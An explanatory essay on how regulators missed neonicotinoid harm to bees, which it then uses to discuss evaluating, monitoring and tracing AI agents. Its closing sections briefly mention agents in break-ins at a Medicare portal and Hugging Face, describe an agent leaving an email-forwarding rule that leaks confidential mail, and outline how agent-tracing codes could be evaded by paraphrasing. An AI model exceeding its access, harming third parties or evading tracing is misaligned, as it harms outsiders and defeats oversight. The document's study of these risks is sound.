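The insecticide was imidacloprid, the first of the neonicotinoids, which attack receptors in the nerves of insects. It is systemic, meaning that it spreads from a coated seed through the whole plant and kills pests that feed on the plant, so the farmer may not need to spray. According to *Politics meets Science* (McGrath, 2014), neonicotinoids had a reputation for very low toxicity to mammals and for doing less harm to useful insects than older insecticides did. By 2010 they made up about a third of the world insecticide market (Sgolastra et al.).

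### Missing bees in France

Maxim and van der Sluijs trace the French case in *Seed-dressing systemic insecticides and honeybees*. France authorised Gaucho, Bayer's imidacloprid seed coating, for sugar beet in 1991, maize in 1992 and sunflowers in 1993. Each sunflower seed carried 0.7 mg of imidacloprid, about 180,000 times the oral LD50 that EPA uses for honey bees. Bayer promoted Gaucho as a way to reduce air pollution, because the insecticide was supposed to stay in the soil. The commission had a working group on honey bees but did not consult it until 2000.

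Farmers first sowed coated sunflower seed in 1994. Beekeepers then reported that many foragers did not return, and that others huddled on the ground or hovered, disoriented, in front of the hive. In the affected apiaries, the yield of sunflower honey fell by 40–70% in the following years, and 30–50% of hives died over the winter instead of the usual 5–10%. These figures come from beekeepers and describe only the apiaries with problems, not France as a whole. But the symptoms were unusual, because sprays normally leave dead and dying bees in front of the hive, and most of these bees had vanished.

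Bayer ran its own trials and found no risk. Part of the difficulty was detecting the chemical at low concentrations. In 1993 Bayer's method could not detect less than 10 parts per billion (ppb) of imidacloprid in a plant. When public researchers began work in 1997 and 1998, the agriculture ministry told them not to test below 10 ppb, although a technical institute for oilseed crops had estimated that finding the chemical in nectar would require a detection limit of about 1.4 ppb. A 1999 study with a more sensitive method found 3.3 ppb in sunflower pollen and 1.9 ppb in nectar. A laboratory following the ministry's limit would have reported no detectable imidacloprid in either.

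Estimates of the harmful concentration changed even more. In January 1997 three Bayer scientists put the lowest concentration with an observed effect at 5,000 ppb. Tests that Bayer funded soon afterwards put it at 20 ppb, and public researchers saw effects at 3 to 12.5 ppb. There was no standard test, so some laboratories gave bees one dose while others fed them repeatedly, and they looked at different behaviours. One public study found that 0.1 ppb killed half the bees within ten days. A Bayer-funded scientist rejected that result because it was so far below everyone else's.

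In January 1999 the agriculture minister suspended Gaucho on sunflowers as a precaution. Bayer challenged the decision and lost. Suspending it on maize took five years longer. Bees collect pollen from maize, but the delay was partly because the minister argued that they do not visit it to make honey, as it has no nectar. A scientific committee reviewed 338 references and concluded in 2003 that Gaucho posed a serious risk on both crops, and the minister suspended its use on maize in July 2004. The commission that had backed Gaucho in 1993 kept considering whether it was the only cause of colony losses, rather than whether it posed a serious risk. In 2002 it reported that nobody could show Gaucho on maize to be solely responsible for all colony losses in France, which could be true even if Gaucho caused most of the losses near treated fields.

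Honey records from western France are inconclusive about whether Gaucho harmed bees. One cooperative's beekeepers supplied 8% less sunflower honey in 1995 than their 1988–1994 average, and 42% less in 1998. That timing is consistent with Gaucho being the cause. But the decline continued after the 1999 ban and reached 57% in 2001. Bees might still have been collecting pollen from treated maize, or untreated sunflowers might have taken up imidacloprid left in the soil. Farmers had also started using another insecticidal seed coating, fipronil. Any of these could explain why the ban did not help, but it is also possible that Gaucho was never the main cause of the decline.

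The evidence from sowing dust was much clearer. Sowing machines that use air to handle the seed rubbed off part of the coating and blew it onto nearby flowers. After mass poisonings of honey bees during maize sowing, Italy, Germany and Slovenia restricted neonicotinoid coatings, as Sgolastra and colleagues recount.

### Two experiments from 2012

Sgolastra and colleagues count two experiments from 2012 among the pivotal ones, because they tested doses too low to kill bees directly. In one, a French team glued radio tags to 653 honey bees. They fed half of them 1.34 nanograms (ng) of thiamethoxam, another neonicotinoid, released all of them up to a kilometre from the hive, and recorded which ones returned. They calculated the share of bees lost because of the insecticide roughly as

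loss = 1 − (share of treated bees that returned / share of untreated bees that returned)

The loss was 10.2% among bees that knew the way home and 31.6% among bees released at random places. Even among bees released 70 metres from the hive, it was 6.1%. For comparison, about 15% of foragers die on an ordinary day. In the team's population model, these losses made colonies decline sharply if 90% of their foragers fed on treated flowers every day.

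How realistic the dose was depends on the crop. At 1.9 ppb, the level in the French sunflowers, a bee would have to swallow 0.7 grams of nectar to get 1.34 ng, more than twice the 0.292 grams that EPA assumes she consumes in a day. At 10 ppb, a level researchers later measured in Swedish rape, she would get that dose from less than half a day's food. The experimental bees also took the whole dose in a single drink. The experiment showed convincingly that a bee can survive a dose and still not get home, but the prediction that colonies would collapse depends on exposure assumptions that will often be too high.

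British researchers did the other experiment, with 75 bumblebee colonies. For two weeks in the laboratory, 25 colonies received clean food, 25 received pollen with 6 ppb and sugar water with 0.7 ppb of imidacloprid, and 25 received twice those concentrations. All the colonies were then free to forage outdoors for six weeks.

| Treatment | Colony weight compared with controls | New queens per colony |
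|---|---|---|
| Clean food | – | 13.7 |
| Low dose | 8% lower | 2.0 |
| High dose | 12% lower | 1.4 |

The small loss of weight could accompany a large loss of queens because only the largest bumblebee colonies produce many queens. New queens are the only members of a colony that live through the winter, so a test that only weighed the colonies would have missed most of the harm. The colonies had no other food during the two weeks of treatment, which probably raised their exposure, although oilseed rape flowers for longer than two weeks.

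### How the EU restricted three chemicals

In January 2013 EFSA published reviews of imidacloprid, clothianidin and thiamethoxam. Its scientists considered exposure through nectar and pollen, dust from sowing, and guttation fluid, the drops of sap that some plants exude. They concluded that all three chemicals posed a significant threat to honey bees when farmers used them on flowering crops. Member states voted twice on a proposal to restrict them. In the April vote, 15 countries were in favour, eight were against and four abstained. This was inconclusive under the EU's weighted voting, so the Commission imposed the restrictions itself. From December 2013 farmers could not sow seed coated with any of the three chemicals for crops that attract bees or for spring cereals, but they could still use it for winter cereals and in greenhouses.

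According to McGrath, both sides exaggerated. A petition with 2.6 million signatures called on governments to "save bees from extinction", a phrase that the ecologist Lynn Dicks called absurd in *Nature*. The British government defended its vote against the proposal partly by citing a study by its own agency, which had found no clear relation between neonicotinoids and the performance of bumblebee colonies. Goulson (2015) reanalysed the agency's data in *Neonicotinoids impact bumblebee colony fitness in the field* and found that colonies with more neonicotinoid in their food grew less and produced fewer queens. Goulson was not neutral either, since he had worked on the 2012 bumblebee experiment and founded a bumblebee charity, but anyone could repeat his calculation.

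The manufacturers objected that the restrictions were based mostly on laboratory studies and artificial feeding. The objection was reasonable given the evidence available in 2013, and researchers could only test it by studying bees in real fields.

### What happened in real fields

When Swedish researchers planned their own trial, they could find only one earlier field study of clothianidin in oilseed rape, a 2007 Canadian study that found no harm to honey bees. *Inventering av risken för förgiftning av bin med växtskyddsmedel av typen neonikotinoider* (Rundlöf, Bommarco and colleagues, 2015) points out that the Canadian study's fields covered only one hectare and that some treated and untreated fields were 295 metres apart. Some nectar from colonies beside the untreated fields contained clothianidin, presumably because those bees had visited the treated fields.

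Rundlöf and colleagues used 16 fields of spring rape, more than 4 km apart, and chose eight at random to receive clothianidin-coated seed. They put six honey bee colonies, six bumblebee colonies and 27 red mason bee cocoons beside each field. Honey bee colonies at treated fields grew as large, made as much honey and survived the winter as well as those at untreated fields. Bumblebee colonies at treated fields grew much less and produced fewer queens. Mason bees built nests at six of the eight untreated fields and at none of the treated ones.

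The mason bee result is stronger than the number of bees might suggest. Each field had only 12 females, and *The environmental risks of neonicotinoid pesticides* warns against drawing firm conclusions from so small a sample. But if six of the 16 fields would have had nests with or without treatment, the chance that all six would be among the eight untreated fields is 28/8,008, or about 0.35%. The experiment doesn't explain why the bees failed to nest.

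But exposure in the Swedish fields was high. *Review of field and monitoring studies* reports 6.6–23 ppb of clothianidin in pollen from those fields, compared with at most 1.6 ppb in a study of winter rape. The Swedish crop was spring rape, which flowers sooner after sowing, and this may explain some of the difference. *Effects of exposure to winter oilseed rape grown from thiamethoxam-treated seed* describes another trial, in which mason bees at six pairs of fields showed no significant effect over two years. But on average, rape supplied at most 31% of the pollen in their nests at any site, while oak supplied up to 86%.

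*Clothianidin seed-treatment has no detectable negative impact on honeybee colonies* (Osterman, Wintermantel and colleagues, 2019) covers a second year of the Swedish honey bee study, with 40 of the original 96 colonies, and again reports no harm. Between May 2013 and April 2014, 15 colonies from treated fields and 13 from untreated ones died, mostly after swarming or replacing their queen. In the second year, colonies at treated fields raised more brood than those at untreated fields, but they had started slightly weaker because of the beekeepers' work and may have been catching up. But SLU, the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences, reports that the bumblebee colonies at treated fields produced substantially fewer and smaller queens and males.

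Woodcock, Bullock and colleagues ran a similar experiment at 33 sites in three countries (*Country-specific effects of neonicotinoid pesticides on honey bees and wild bees*, 2017). They randomly assigned each site to clothianidin, thiamethoxam or no neonicotinoid. Syngenta and Bayer paid for most of the experiment, and an independent committee reviewed the design and analysis. The table shows how many honey bees the colonies at clothianidin sites had after the winter.

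| Country | Sites | Honey bee workers after winter |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 12 | 24% fewer than at untreated sites |
| Germany | 9 | No effect |
| United Kingdom | 12 | Too few hives survived for a statistical test |

During flowering, some measures of honey bee colonies were worse at treated sites in Hungary and the UK but better in Germany. Honey bees in Hungary and the UK relied more on oilseed rape and had more disease, which might explain the difference. But each country had only three or four sites per treatment, and the study covered many outcomes for two chemicals in three countries, so some of the significant results could be due to chance. The clothianidin coating also contained a second insecticide, and in Hungary the fungicides on the treated and untreated seeds differed, so clothianidin may not have caused the 24% loss on its own.

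Among the wild bees in the same experiment, seed treatment had no direct effect on the number of bumblebee queens or mason bee eggs. But bumblebee colonies with more neonicotinoid in their nests produced fewer queens. Part of that residue was imidacloprid, which nobody had applied in the experiment and which probably came from earlier use in the area. If so, the untreated fields also contained neonicotinoids, and comparing them with treated fields would understate the harm. For mason bees, the link between residue and reproduction was very weak, and it disappeared when the researchers left out sites with imidacloprid.

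### The industry trials

The manufacturers cited several field studies as evidence that neonicotinoids were safe. One programme in northern Germany used two very large areas to avoid the main weakness of the Canadian trial. *Large-scale monitoring of effects of clothianidin-dressed OSR seeds on pollinating insects* (Sterk, Peters and colleagues, 2016) compared bumblebees in 65 square kilometres where farmers grew coated rape with bumblebees in a reference area of the same size. Each area had six locations with ten hives each. Peters, Gao and Zumkier put 1,500 mason bee cocoons at each location. Neither area had other crops that attract pollinators, so the bees had little reason to feed on anything except the local rape and wild plants.

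Only one area was treated, though, and only one was not, so the trial had the same replication problem as a study with many hives beside a single field. Let A be the variation between areas, H the variation between hives in the same area, k the number of areas per treatment and h the number of hives in each. The standard error of the difference between treated and untreated bees is then

√(2 × (A² + H²/h) / k)

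If A is 15% and H is 30%, one area per treatment with 60 hives gives a standard error of 22%. Eight fields per treatment with six hives each give 10%, if fields vary as much as areas do, even though that design uses fewer hives. A study with a standard error of 22% would usually miss a 20% loss. Researchers with only one area per treatment cannot measure A, so they cannot calculate the standard error from their own data.

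In the field trials, neonicotinoid coatings harmed bumblebees at some sites and probably harmed solitary bees too, but honey bee colonies often showed no detectable effect. EFSA reassessed the evidence, including the new field studies, and in 2018 EU member states agreed to ban all outdoor use of the three chemicals. Farmers may still use them in permanent greenhouses.

### Which tests missed what

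Assessors had tested imidacloprid on bees before the ban and knew it was extremely toxic to them. The table, which draws mainly on Sgolastra and colleagues, compares each property of neonicotinoids with how regulators assessed these insecticides when they first approved them.

| Property | What assessors did | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
| Moves into pollen and nectar | Considered sprays only | Bees eating contaminated food throughout flowering |
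| Persists for months or years | Looked at the treated crop around the time of application | Residues in weeds and later crops |
| Comes as a seed coating | Measured exposure in grams per hectare | The concentration in the flower |
| Rubs off as dust | Left it out | Poisoning during sowing |
| Affects behaviour at low doses | Counted deaths after a single dose | Bees that lost their way, colonies without new queens |
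| Interacts with fungicides | Tested one pesticide at a time | Combinations more toxic than their parts |

The threshold for further assessment under the hazard quotient described earlier was meant only for sprays, so it did not cover Gaucho. At 70 grams per hectare and an LD50 of 0.0039 micrograms, Gaucho has a quotient of about 18,000, or 360 times that threshold.

Even with the route of exposure corrected, the sunflower nectar would pass. Each day, a bee that eats 0.292 grams of nectar containing 1.9 ppb of imidacloprid takes in 0.55 ng. That gives a short-term quotient of 0.14 and, with EPA's no-effect dose of 1.1 ng, a long-term quotient of 0.5, both below EPA's levels of concern. The nectar fails only if assessors accept the French public researchers' finding that 0.21 ng or less changes behaviour, which makes the quotient at least 2.6. The judgement on whether Gaucho on sunflowers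 endangered honey bees therefore depends largely on which behavioural experiments one believes.

Bayer reported this persistence in its 1999 dossier, which gave half-lives in soil of 188 and 249 days, so between 26% and 36% would remain after a year. EU rules limited the half-life to three months unless the company could show that the residues did no unacceptable harm. French researchers later found 1–2 ppb of the insecticide in the flower heads of untreated sunflowers grown a year after treated ones, about as much as in the nectar of the treated crop.

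The effect of fungicides is still a gap in the field evidence. In the Swedish trial, all the seeds carried a fungicide, whether or not they carried clothianidin. This was the right way to isolate the effect of clothianidin, but it can't show whether clothianidin would have done less harm without the fungicide.

### Other causes and the price of a ban

Bees face many problems besides neonicotinoids. Osterman and colleagues describe disease as the main driver of honey bee colony losses, with the parasitic mite *Varroa destructor* and the viruses it spreads doing the most harm. According to McGrath, three bumblebee species disappeared from Britain before neonicotinoids were sold there. In France, a survey of professional beekeepers found average winter losses of around 30% in 2007–2008, more than three years after the maize ban, though the main beekeepers' union said the heavy summer losses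 in farming areas had stopped.

Several causes can also act together. In one experiment that Maxim and van der Sluijs cite, honey bees with both a gut parasite and imidacloprid in their food died at a higher rate than bees with either alone. Infected bees eat more, so they swallow more insecticide. A healthy colony in a field trial may therefore tolerate a dose that a sick one could not, and evidence that disease killed bees does not rule out a contribution from the pesticide.

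The bans also had costs, but the figures are unreliable. French farmers reported losing 500,000 tonnes of maize, worth €50 million, in 2005. Some attributed the loss to the ban on seed coatings and others to that year's drought. Yields in 2007, still without Gaucho, were the best in more than a decade. The ban probably cost sunflower growers little, since many had been paying for protection against a pest they didn't have. The oilseed institute rates the risk from wireworms, a soil pest, as low or zero in most places where French farmers grow sunflowers.

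British oilseed rape growers seem to have had a harder time. GWCT's *Neonicotinoid regulations*, a wildlife charity's guide from before the 2018 ban, explains that farmers went back to pyrethroids, an older class of insecticide. Many pests were resistant, so some farmers sprayed up to five times and still lost crops, and others gave up growing rape. Pyrethroids can also harm bees and are particularly toxic to aquatic invertebrates. GWCT doesn't estimate whether the switch left bees better or worse off. A regulator would need that comparison to judge a ban, and couldn't get it by testing only the banned chemical.

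### Successors, and the position in 2026

Companies also promoted new insecticides as safer for bees. Sulfoxaflor and flupyradifurone belong to different chemical classes from the neonicotinoids, but they act on the same receptors. In 2018 Siviter and colleagues reported that bumblebee colonies exposed to sulfoxaflor produced about half as many queens and males as unexposed colonies. A year later Tosi and Nieh found that flupyradifurone impaired honey bees' behaviour and survival, especially in combination with a fungicide. Tests that count only deaths and assess one product at a time would again miss or understate these effects. A US court had already overturned sulfoxaflor's approval in 2015 because the data on bees were inadequate, and the EU limited the insecticide to permanent greenhouses in 2022.

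The EU's outdoor ban on imidacloprid, clothianidin and thiamethoxam is still in force in 2026, although some governments have granted emergency permits since 2018. Rules elsewhere are generally looser. The dispute in Europe has moved to acetamiprid, a neonicotinoid the ban does not cover. According to PAN Europe's *Acetamiprid in food* (2026), the European Parliament's environment committee voted on December 1 to block higher limits for acetamiprid residues in several foods, including honey and plums. The vote does not decide whether farmers may use the chemical.

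### Five kinds of failure, with a check for each

Tests of neonicotinoids failed in five general ways that could also affect tests of AI agents. The checks suggested here are untested, and each covers only part of the problem.

Assessors considered bees' exposure to sprays but left out nectar and dust. Evaluators of an AI agent could look for similar omissions by listing beforehand every person and system they expect it to contact, then comparing the list with the logs. Any unlisted contact would mean that their exposure estimate was wrong, even if nobody came to harm. The logs could also miss contacts, just as the French chemists' method missed residues in nectar, so evaluators would need to send a few harmless requests through each channel and see whether the logs record them. Imidacloprid's route was at least predictable, because the product was designed to be taken up by the plant. An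 agent can affect others by a new route in its next version or task, so evaluators would have to repeat the check.

A 48-hour test is too short for a chemical that bees eat for weeks and that stays in the soil for years. An AI agent's effects can also outlast its task. Suppose an agent sets up a rule that forwards a manager's email to a contractor, finishes the job and leaves the rule in place. Evaluators who stopped the test when the task ended would see at most one forwarded message. They could instead keep the simulated office running for another month, with new confidential messages arriving, and count how many reach outsiders.

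Colony weight was the wrong thing to measure in bumblebee colonies that had stopped producing queens. A test of an AI agent might make a similar mistake if it counted the agent's unauthorised changes but not the work the agent causes for other people. Evaluators could measure that work by paying people to act as recipients of the agent's messages and timing how long they take to deal with the messages and correct any mistakes. They could then compare this with the time the same people need for messages from a careful human assistant. This is expensive, but a few dozen people would be enough to detect a large difference.

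Honey bees were the wrong stand-in for solitary mason bees, largely because a big colony can replace lost workers. Organisations also differ in how much harm they can withstand. A retailer with a support department can handle 50 mistaken enquiries, while a self-employed plumber might lose a day's work answering them. Evaluators could run the same task twice, changing only the number of simulated staff at the third party from ten to one. If the harm differs greatly, they cannot use results from the large organisation to judge the harm to the small one.

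Testing one product at a time misses interactions, as it did with fungicides. To find them, evaluators need four groups: neither agent, agent A alone, agent B alone, and both. The interaction is

harm with both − harm with A − harm with B + harm with neither

Suppose two companies' scheduling agents use the same clinic's booking page. No patients lose their appointments when neither agent is running, 1% do when either runs alone, and 8% do when both run, because the agents keep overwriting each other's changes. The interaction adds 6 percentage points to the 2 expected from the agents' separate effects, and neither developer would see it in its own tests. Twenty common agents make 190 pairs, which is too many to test in detail. Sgolastra and colleagues suggest that regulators test the pesticide mixtures most likely to occur in a given farming area, and evaluators could start with the agents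 that most often work on the same websites.

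## Watching for harm after approval

Some harm appears only once people use a product widely or for many years. One example is the harm to peregrine falcons from DDT, an insecticide that came into general use in the 1940s. The British biologist Derek Ratcliffe compared falcon eggs that collectors had taken over many decades, and reported in *Decrease in Eggshell Weight in Certain Birds of Prey* (1967) that shells laid from about 1947 onwards were roughly a fifth lighter than earlier ones. DDT had built up in the falcons' prey, and its breakdown product thinned the shells, so many eggs broke in the nest. There was no programme to monitor for this, and Ratcliffe could detect it only because hobbyists had collected eggs before DDT went on sale. By the time he published, farmers had been using DDT for about twenty years.

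Some harm is too rare for a trial to detect. If a product does damage on 1 in 10,000 treated fields, a trial on 16 fields has a 0.16% chance of showing it, but use on a million fields will produce about 100 cases. Trials can also miss harm from misuse, because trial staff follow the label and some farmers don't. They can also miss the effect of most farms in a region using the same product, which makes it harder for wildlife to recover.

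### Reports from companies and the public

In the United States, federal pesticide law requires a company that has registered a pesticide to tell EPA about any new information on unreasonable adverse effects, including complaints from customers and neighbours. EPA's regulations set the deadlines by severity. The company must report a human death within 15 days. It may collect reports of major wildlife incidents for 30 days and then has another 30 to submit them. An incident is major if it affects, for example, 200 birds of a flocking species, 50 songbirds or five birds of prey. For most smaller incidents, the company sends only periodic totals, with little detail. EPA can respond by changing the label or moving to cancel the product.

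This duty is weak because a company has to report what it learns but doesn't have to look for harm. A farmer whose spray killed a neighbour's bees has little reason to tell the manufacturer. The neighbour can report directly to EPA or a state agency, but first has to suspect that a pesticide killed the bees. Even a complete list of incidents would not give a rate, because it wouldn't show how many fields were sprayed without incident.

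Under the United Kingdom's Wildlife Incident Investigation Scheme, anyone who finds a dead animal and suspects poisoning can call a free number. Government laboratories examine the body and test it for pesticides, and beekeepers can send in dead bees. Investigators then decide whether the cause was approved use, careless misuse or deliberate abuse, such as poisoned bait left for birds of prey. Approved use is the most important finding for regulators because it means that following the label did not prevent the death.

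The scheme depends on somebody finding a body. Suppose, for illustration, that people find 5% of the birds a pesticide kills and report a tenth of those. Then 1,000 deaths lead to five reports. Small animals and animals harmed slowly are even less likely to reach a laboratory. The scheme would also have struggled to investigate the French bee losses of the 1990s, because beekeepers had few bodies to send.

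### Pesticide vigilance in France

France combines incident reports with measurements. Under a 2014 law, its food and environmental safety agency, ANSES, runs a system called phytopharmacovigilance, funded by a tax on pesticide sales. Manufacturers, distributors, advisers and professional users must report adverse effects. ANSES also gathers results from existing programmes that monitor water, air, food, wildlife, bees and farm workers' health, and can commission studies to fill gaps.

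ANSES also authorises pesticide products in France, so it can act on what it finds. Monitoring showed that breakdown products of the weedkiller S-metolachlor were widespread in French groundwater, often above the legal limit. In 2023 the agency moved to withdraw the chemical's main uses, and in early 2024 the EU declined to renew its approval. Beekeepers and birdwatchers would not have noticed this contamination. However, laboratories detect only the substances they test for, and much of the data comes from programmes that other bodies set up for other purposes.

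Milner and Boyd argued for this kind of system in *Toward Pesticidovigilance* (2017). Boyd was then chief scientific adviser to the British environment ministry, where Milner had also worked. They compared pesticides with medicines, whose regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after approval because clinical trials are too small to find them all. They argued that pesticide regulators wrongly assume a chemical that passes laboratory and field tests will be harmless when farmers use it on an industrial scale. They also pointed out that Britain did not systematically monitor pesticide residues in the environment and set no safe limit on the total amount used across a landscape.

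Monitoring pesticides takes far more measurement than monitoring medicines, which weakens the comparison between them. A patient who feels ill can tell a doctor what she took and when, but regulators have to detect harm to stream insects themselves. The case for limiting total use, for example through the regional toxicity budgets described earlier, doesn't depend on this comparison. Without such a limit, regulators who watch for harm can act only after the damage has begun.

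### Approvals that expire

The EU also reviews its approvals on a schedule. According to Friends of the Earth Europe's *Pesticide omnibus* (2026), a first approval currently lasts 10 years and a renewal 15. A company must apply for renewal before the period ends, and the application triggers a new risk assessment using evidence that has appeared since the last one (Ecotox Blog, *European Commission proposes indefinite approval of pesticide active substances*).

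Renewal can catch problems that nobody has complained about, because the company has to make its case again on every point. Thiacloprid, the neonicotinoid in several of the pond experiments, lost its approval this way in 2020, largely because its breakdown products could contaminate groundwater. But the process is slow, and the Commission has often extended approvals while late assessments continued. In February 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that it may not grant these extensions automatically.

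In December 2025 the Commission proposed ending routine renewal for most active substances. The change is part of Omnibus X, a package that would amend ten EU laws on food and feed. Approvals would no longer expire by default, and regulators would reassess a substance when specific concerns arose. Only certain categories, such as particularly hazardous substances, would keep a fixed schedule. The proposal would also let farmers keep using a banned product for up to three years if they had no other reasonable way to protect a crop.

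The Commission argues that regulators could then concentrate on the substances that pose real risks instead of repeating work on the others. It hopes to cut administrative costs by 25–35%, according to Ecotox Blog. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification and strengthening of food and feed safety requirements*, the whole package would save businesses an estimated €335.6 million a year from 2027, plus another €93 million a year from 2029 as the pesticide changes take effect. Public authorities would save an estimated €661 million a year.

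*Ecotox Blog* objects that many chronic and ecosystem-level effects become evident only after years of use. In September 2026, 573 scientists and doctors asked Parliament to pause negotiations until there had been an independent impact assessment. *Food and feed omnibus* (Giufrè, 2026) reports that the Commission had not done one. It had published a page-and-a-half call for evidence, received more than 6,440 comments in four weeks, and made its proposal two months later. *X Marks The Spot* (Thin, 2026) reports a campaigner's warning that member states could no longer rely on the latest independent research when they authorise products.

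The history of neonicotinoids supports both sides. New evidence prompted EFSA's 2013 reviews outside the renewal schedule, and they led to restrictions. But French beekeepers had been reporting problems for almost two decades by then. Relying on such reviews also shifts the burden of proof away from the company. With a fixed schedule, the company must show that its product is still acceptable or lose the approval. Without one, somebody else has to produce enough evidence to start a review, and for most chemicals few people are looking for it.

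It therefore matters who can start a reassessment. The European Economic and Social Committee's *Food and feed simplification omnibus* (2026), an opinion from the body that advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, broadly welcomes the package. But the committee wants EFSA to be able to call for a reassessment too, and to use the latest peer-reviewed research when it carries one out. According to Giufrè, Parliament's draft report would instead make re-evaluation optional and harder to trigger, and would make three years the normal period for using up withdrawn products.

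The member states agreed on a more cautious position on September 30, 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (2026) reports that the Council would grant unlimited approval only to low-risk substances. Other substances would get 15 years at first and 25 years on renewal, with exceptions. If new evidence is equally likely to emerge at any point in a cycle, the next scheduled review is on average half a cycle away. Under the Council's plan, that average would rise from 7.5 to 12.5 years for substances already renewed once, unless somebody triggered an earlier review.

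The Council had hoped for a deal with Parliament by the end of 2026, but Parliament's vote has slipped to 2027 because its members struggled to agree on a compromise (Sandin, 2026, *Bekämpningsmedel på obestämd tid*). Fifty-two learned societies and medical organisations from 16 countries had called for an independent assessment the day before news of the delay (Boursorama, 2026, *Pesticides*). About a thousand people protested against the package in Strasbourg that same afternoon (Mao, 2026, *«Avec Omnibus X, le futur sera encore pire !»*). For now, the existing expiry dates still apply.

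### What AI developers have to report

AI law has borrowed the duty to report incidents, but with much higher thresholds. The EU's AI Act has one such duty for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable models) and another for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires reports from developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power.

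| | EU: most capable models | EU: high-risk systems | California: SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights law | The same | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain deception of the developer |
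| Who reports, and to whom | Developer, to the EU's AI Office | Provider, to a national authority | Developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Start date | August 2025 | Originally August 2026 | January 2026 |

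For the most capable models, the EU AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. The start date for high-risk systems is less settled, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for most of them until as late as December 2027.

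Injured third parties have a limited role. Under the AI Act, anyone can complain to a national authority about a suspected breach of the law, but the incident report must come from the provider or developer. For general-purpose models, the Act gives only companies that build their own products on the model a specific right to complain to the AI Office. California is more open, requiring its emergency office to give members of the public, as well as developers, a way to report a critical safety incident.

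But few harms to third parties will meet California's definition of a catastrophic risk, which is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The break-ins at the Medicare portal and Hugging Face injured nobody and did far less damage than that. For Hugging Face, a duty to report could arise only from the clause on deception, which requires a model to have deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Under EU law, either case would probably depend on whether a break-in with limited damage counts as serious harm to property. The AI Act also excludes much testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions.

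US pesticide rules, by comparison, treat five dead hawks as a major incident and require at least a count of most smaller incidents. Neither AI law requires a similar count. A developer whose agents waste ten minutes each for a million people, more than 160,000 hours in total, would not have to report it. Regulators could require quarterly totals of complaints from people outside the user's organisation, sorted by type of harm, along with the number of runs. They could then calculate a complaint rate, which they cannot do for pesticides from a list of incidents alone.

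### Finding out whose agent it was

When a British laboratory finds an insecticide in a dead buzzard, it knows which chemical to investigate, even if it can't tell who put the bait out. An AI agent leaves no such residue, and Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Owns This Agent?* why a victim often can't trace it. The victim sees the messages or network traffic but not which company's model produced them. That company has logs linked to customer accounts but can't tell which of its many simultaneous sessions did the harm. In the Hugging Face case, the harm was connected to its source only when two separate investigations met.

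Investigators can sometimes trace an agent through payment records, network logs and court orders, but they have to do this afresh for every incident. Chocron and colleagues propose a quicker method:

1. The victim reports the problem to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body puts a distinctive piece of text, such as an invented reference code, where the agent will read it, and notes the time.
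3. It asks companies that host AI models to search their logs around that time for the code.
4. The company that finds it identifies the account, and can warn or suspend the customer or respond to a court order.

A code works if the operator isn't trying to hide. In the researchers' tests, it found the right session almost every time. A scammer could defeat it by having software paraphrase everything before it reaches the model. For such cases, the researchers use properties of the content that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood combined with a topic and a habit of speech. Any one property can appear in many sessions, so the authorised body secretly picks k properties and the company looks for sessions that contain at least m of them.

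Suppose each property occurs by chance in 10% of sessions, independently of the others, and the company searches 10,000 sessions. If it requires four matches out of five, the expected number of false matches is

10,000 × (5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵) ≈ 4.6

A person can check a list that short. Requiring seven out of nine reduces the expected number to about 0.03. A scammer who doesn't know which properties the investigators chose must remove nearly all the possible ones to be sure of escaping, or 27 out of 30 if the threshold is four. The researchers chose properties the agent needs for its task, so removing them should also make the scam less effective. Their evidence for conversations comes from 200,000 synthetic dialogues, and real calls may be messier.

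The method can't trace an agent that runs entirely on its operator's own computers. It also requires model companies to keep logs and answer honestly, and the agent to read something investigators have planted. If an agent sends one customer's details to a stranger and never returns, investigators have no chance to plant anything. Websites could partly solve this by routinely showing every visitor a different code, so that the code is already in the logs before anything goes wrong.

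Victims also need a place to report harm. The British wildlife scheme provides a phone number, a laboratory and officials who can act, so a person who finds a dead buzzard only has to report it. A similar service for harm caused by AI agents could take reports from people like the German wiki's moderators and send one request to all the large model companies. A volunteer who wrote to each company separately would probably get no useful response, particularly if she could not show that an agent was involved.

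### Logs, withdrawals and new versions

Developers of hosted agents have two advantages over pesticide companies. The first is that they have logs of old runs, so when they learn of a new kind of harm, they can search for earlier cases, much as Ratcliffe went back to old eggs. OpenAI found the Medicare breach this way, though only weeks after it happened. This works only while the logs exist, and some business customers insist that developers delete them quickly.

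A hosted AI model can also be withdrawn faster than a pesticide. Its developer can stop serving it within hours, while stocks of a banned pesticide may stay in use for a year or more and residues can remain in the soil after that. Withdrawal doesn't repair damage already done, and if the developer has published the model's weights, withdrawal is impossible because anyone with a copy can keep running it.

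Frequent updates weaken both advantages. Imidacloprid is the same molecule it was in 1991, so regulators can still learn something about it from a French study from 1999. A finding about an AI model may be out of date when the next version arrives. Suppose an agent harms a third party once in a million runs, one victim in 100 manages to report it to the right developer, and staff need five reports to recognise a pattern. That would take about 500 million runs, or 100 days at five million runs a day. If the developer replaces the model every 60 days, the version that produced the first reports will be gone by then.

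If an automated search of the logs finds half of the harmful runs, the developer will have five cases after ten million runs, which takes two days. For kinds of harm the search isn't designed to find, developers still depend on outside reports, which are so slow that new versions can be released before they arrive.

A developer can keep an old finding useful by turning each incident into a test and running it on every later version. If a new version fails, it still has the problem. A pass is weaker evidence, because training may have removed that one behaviour and left similar ones in place.

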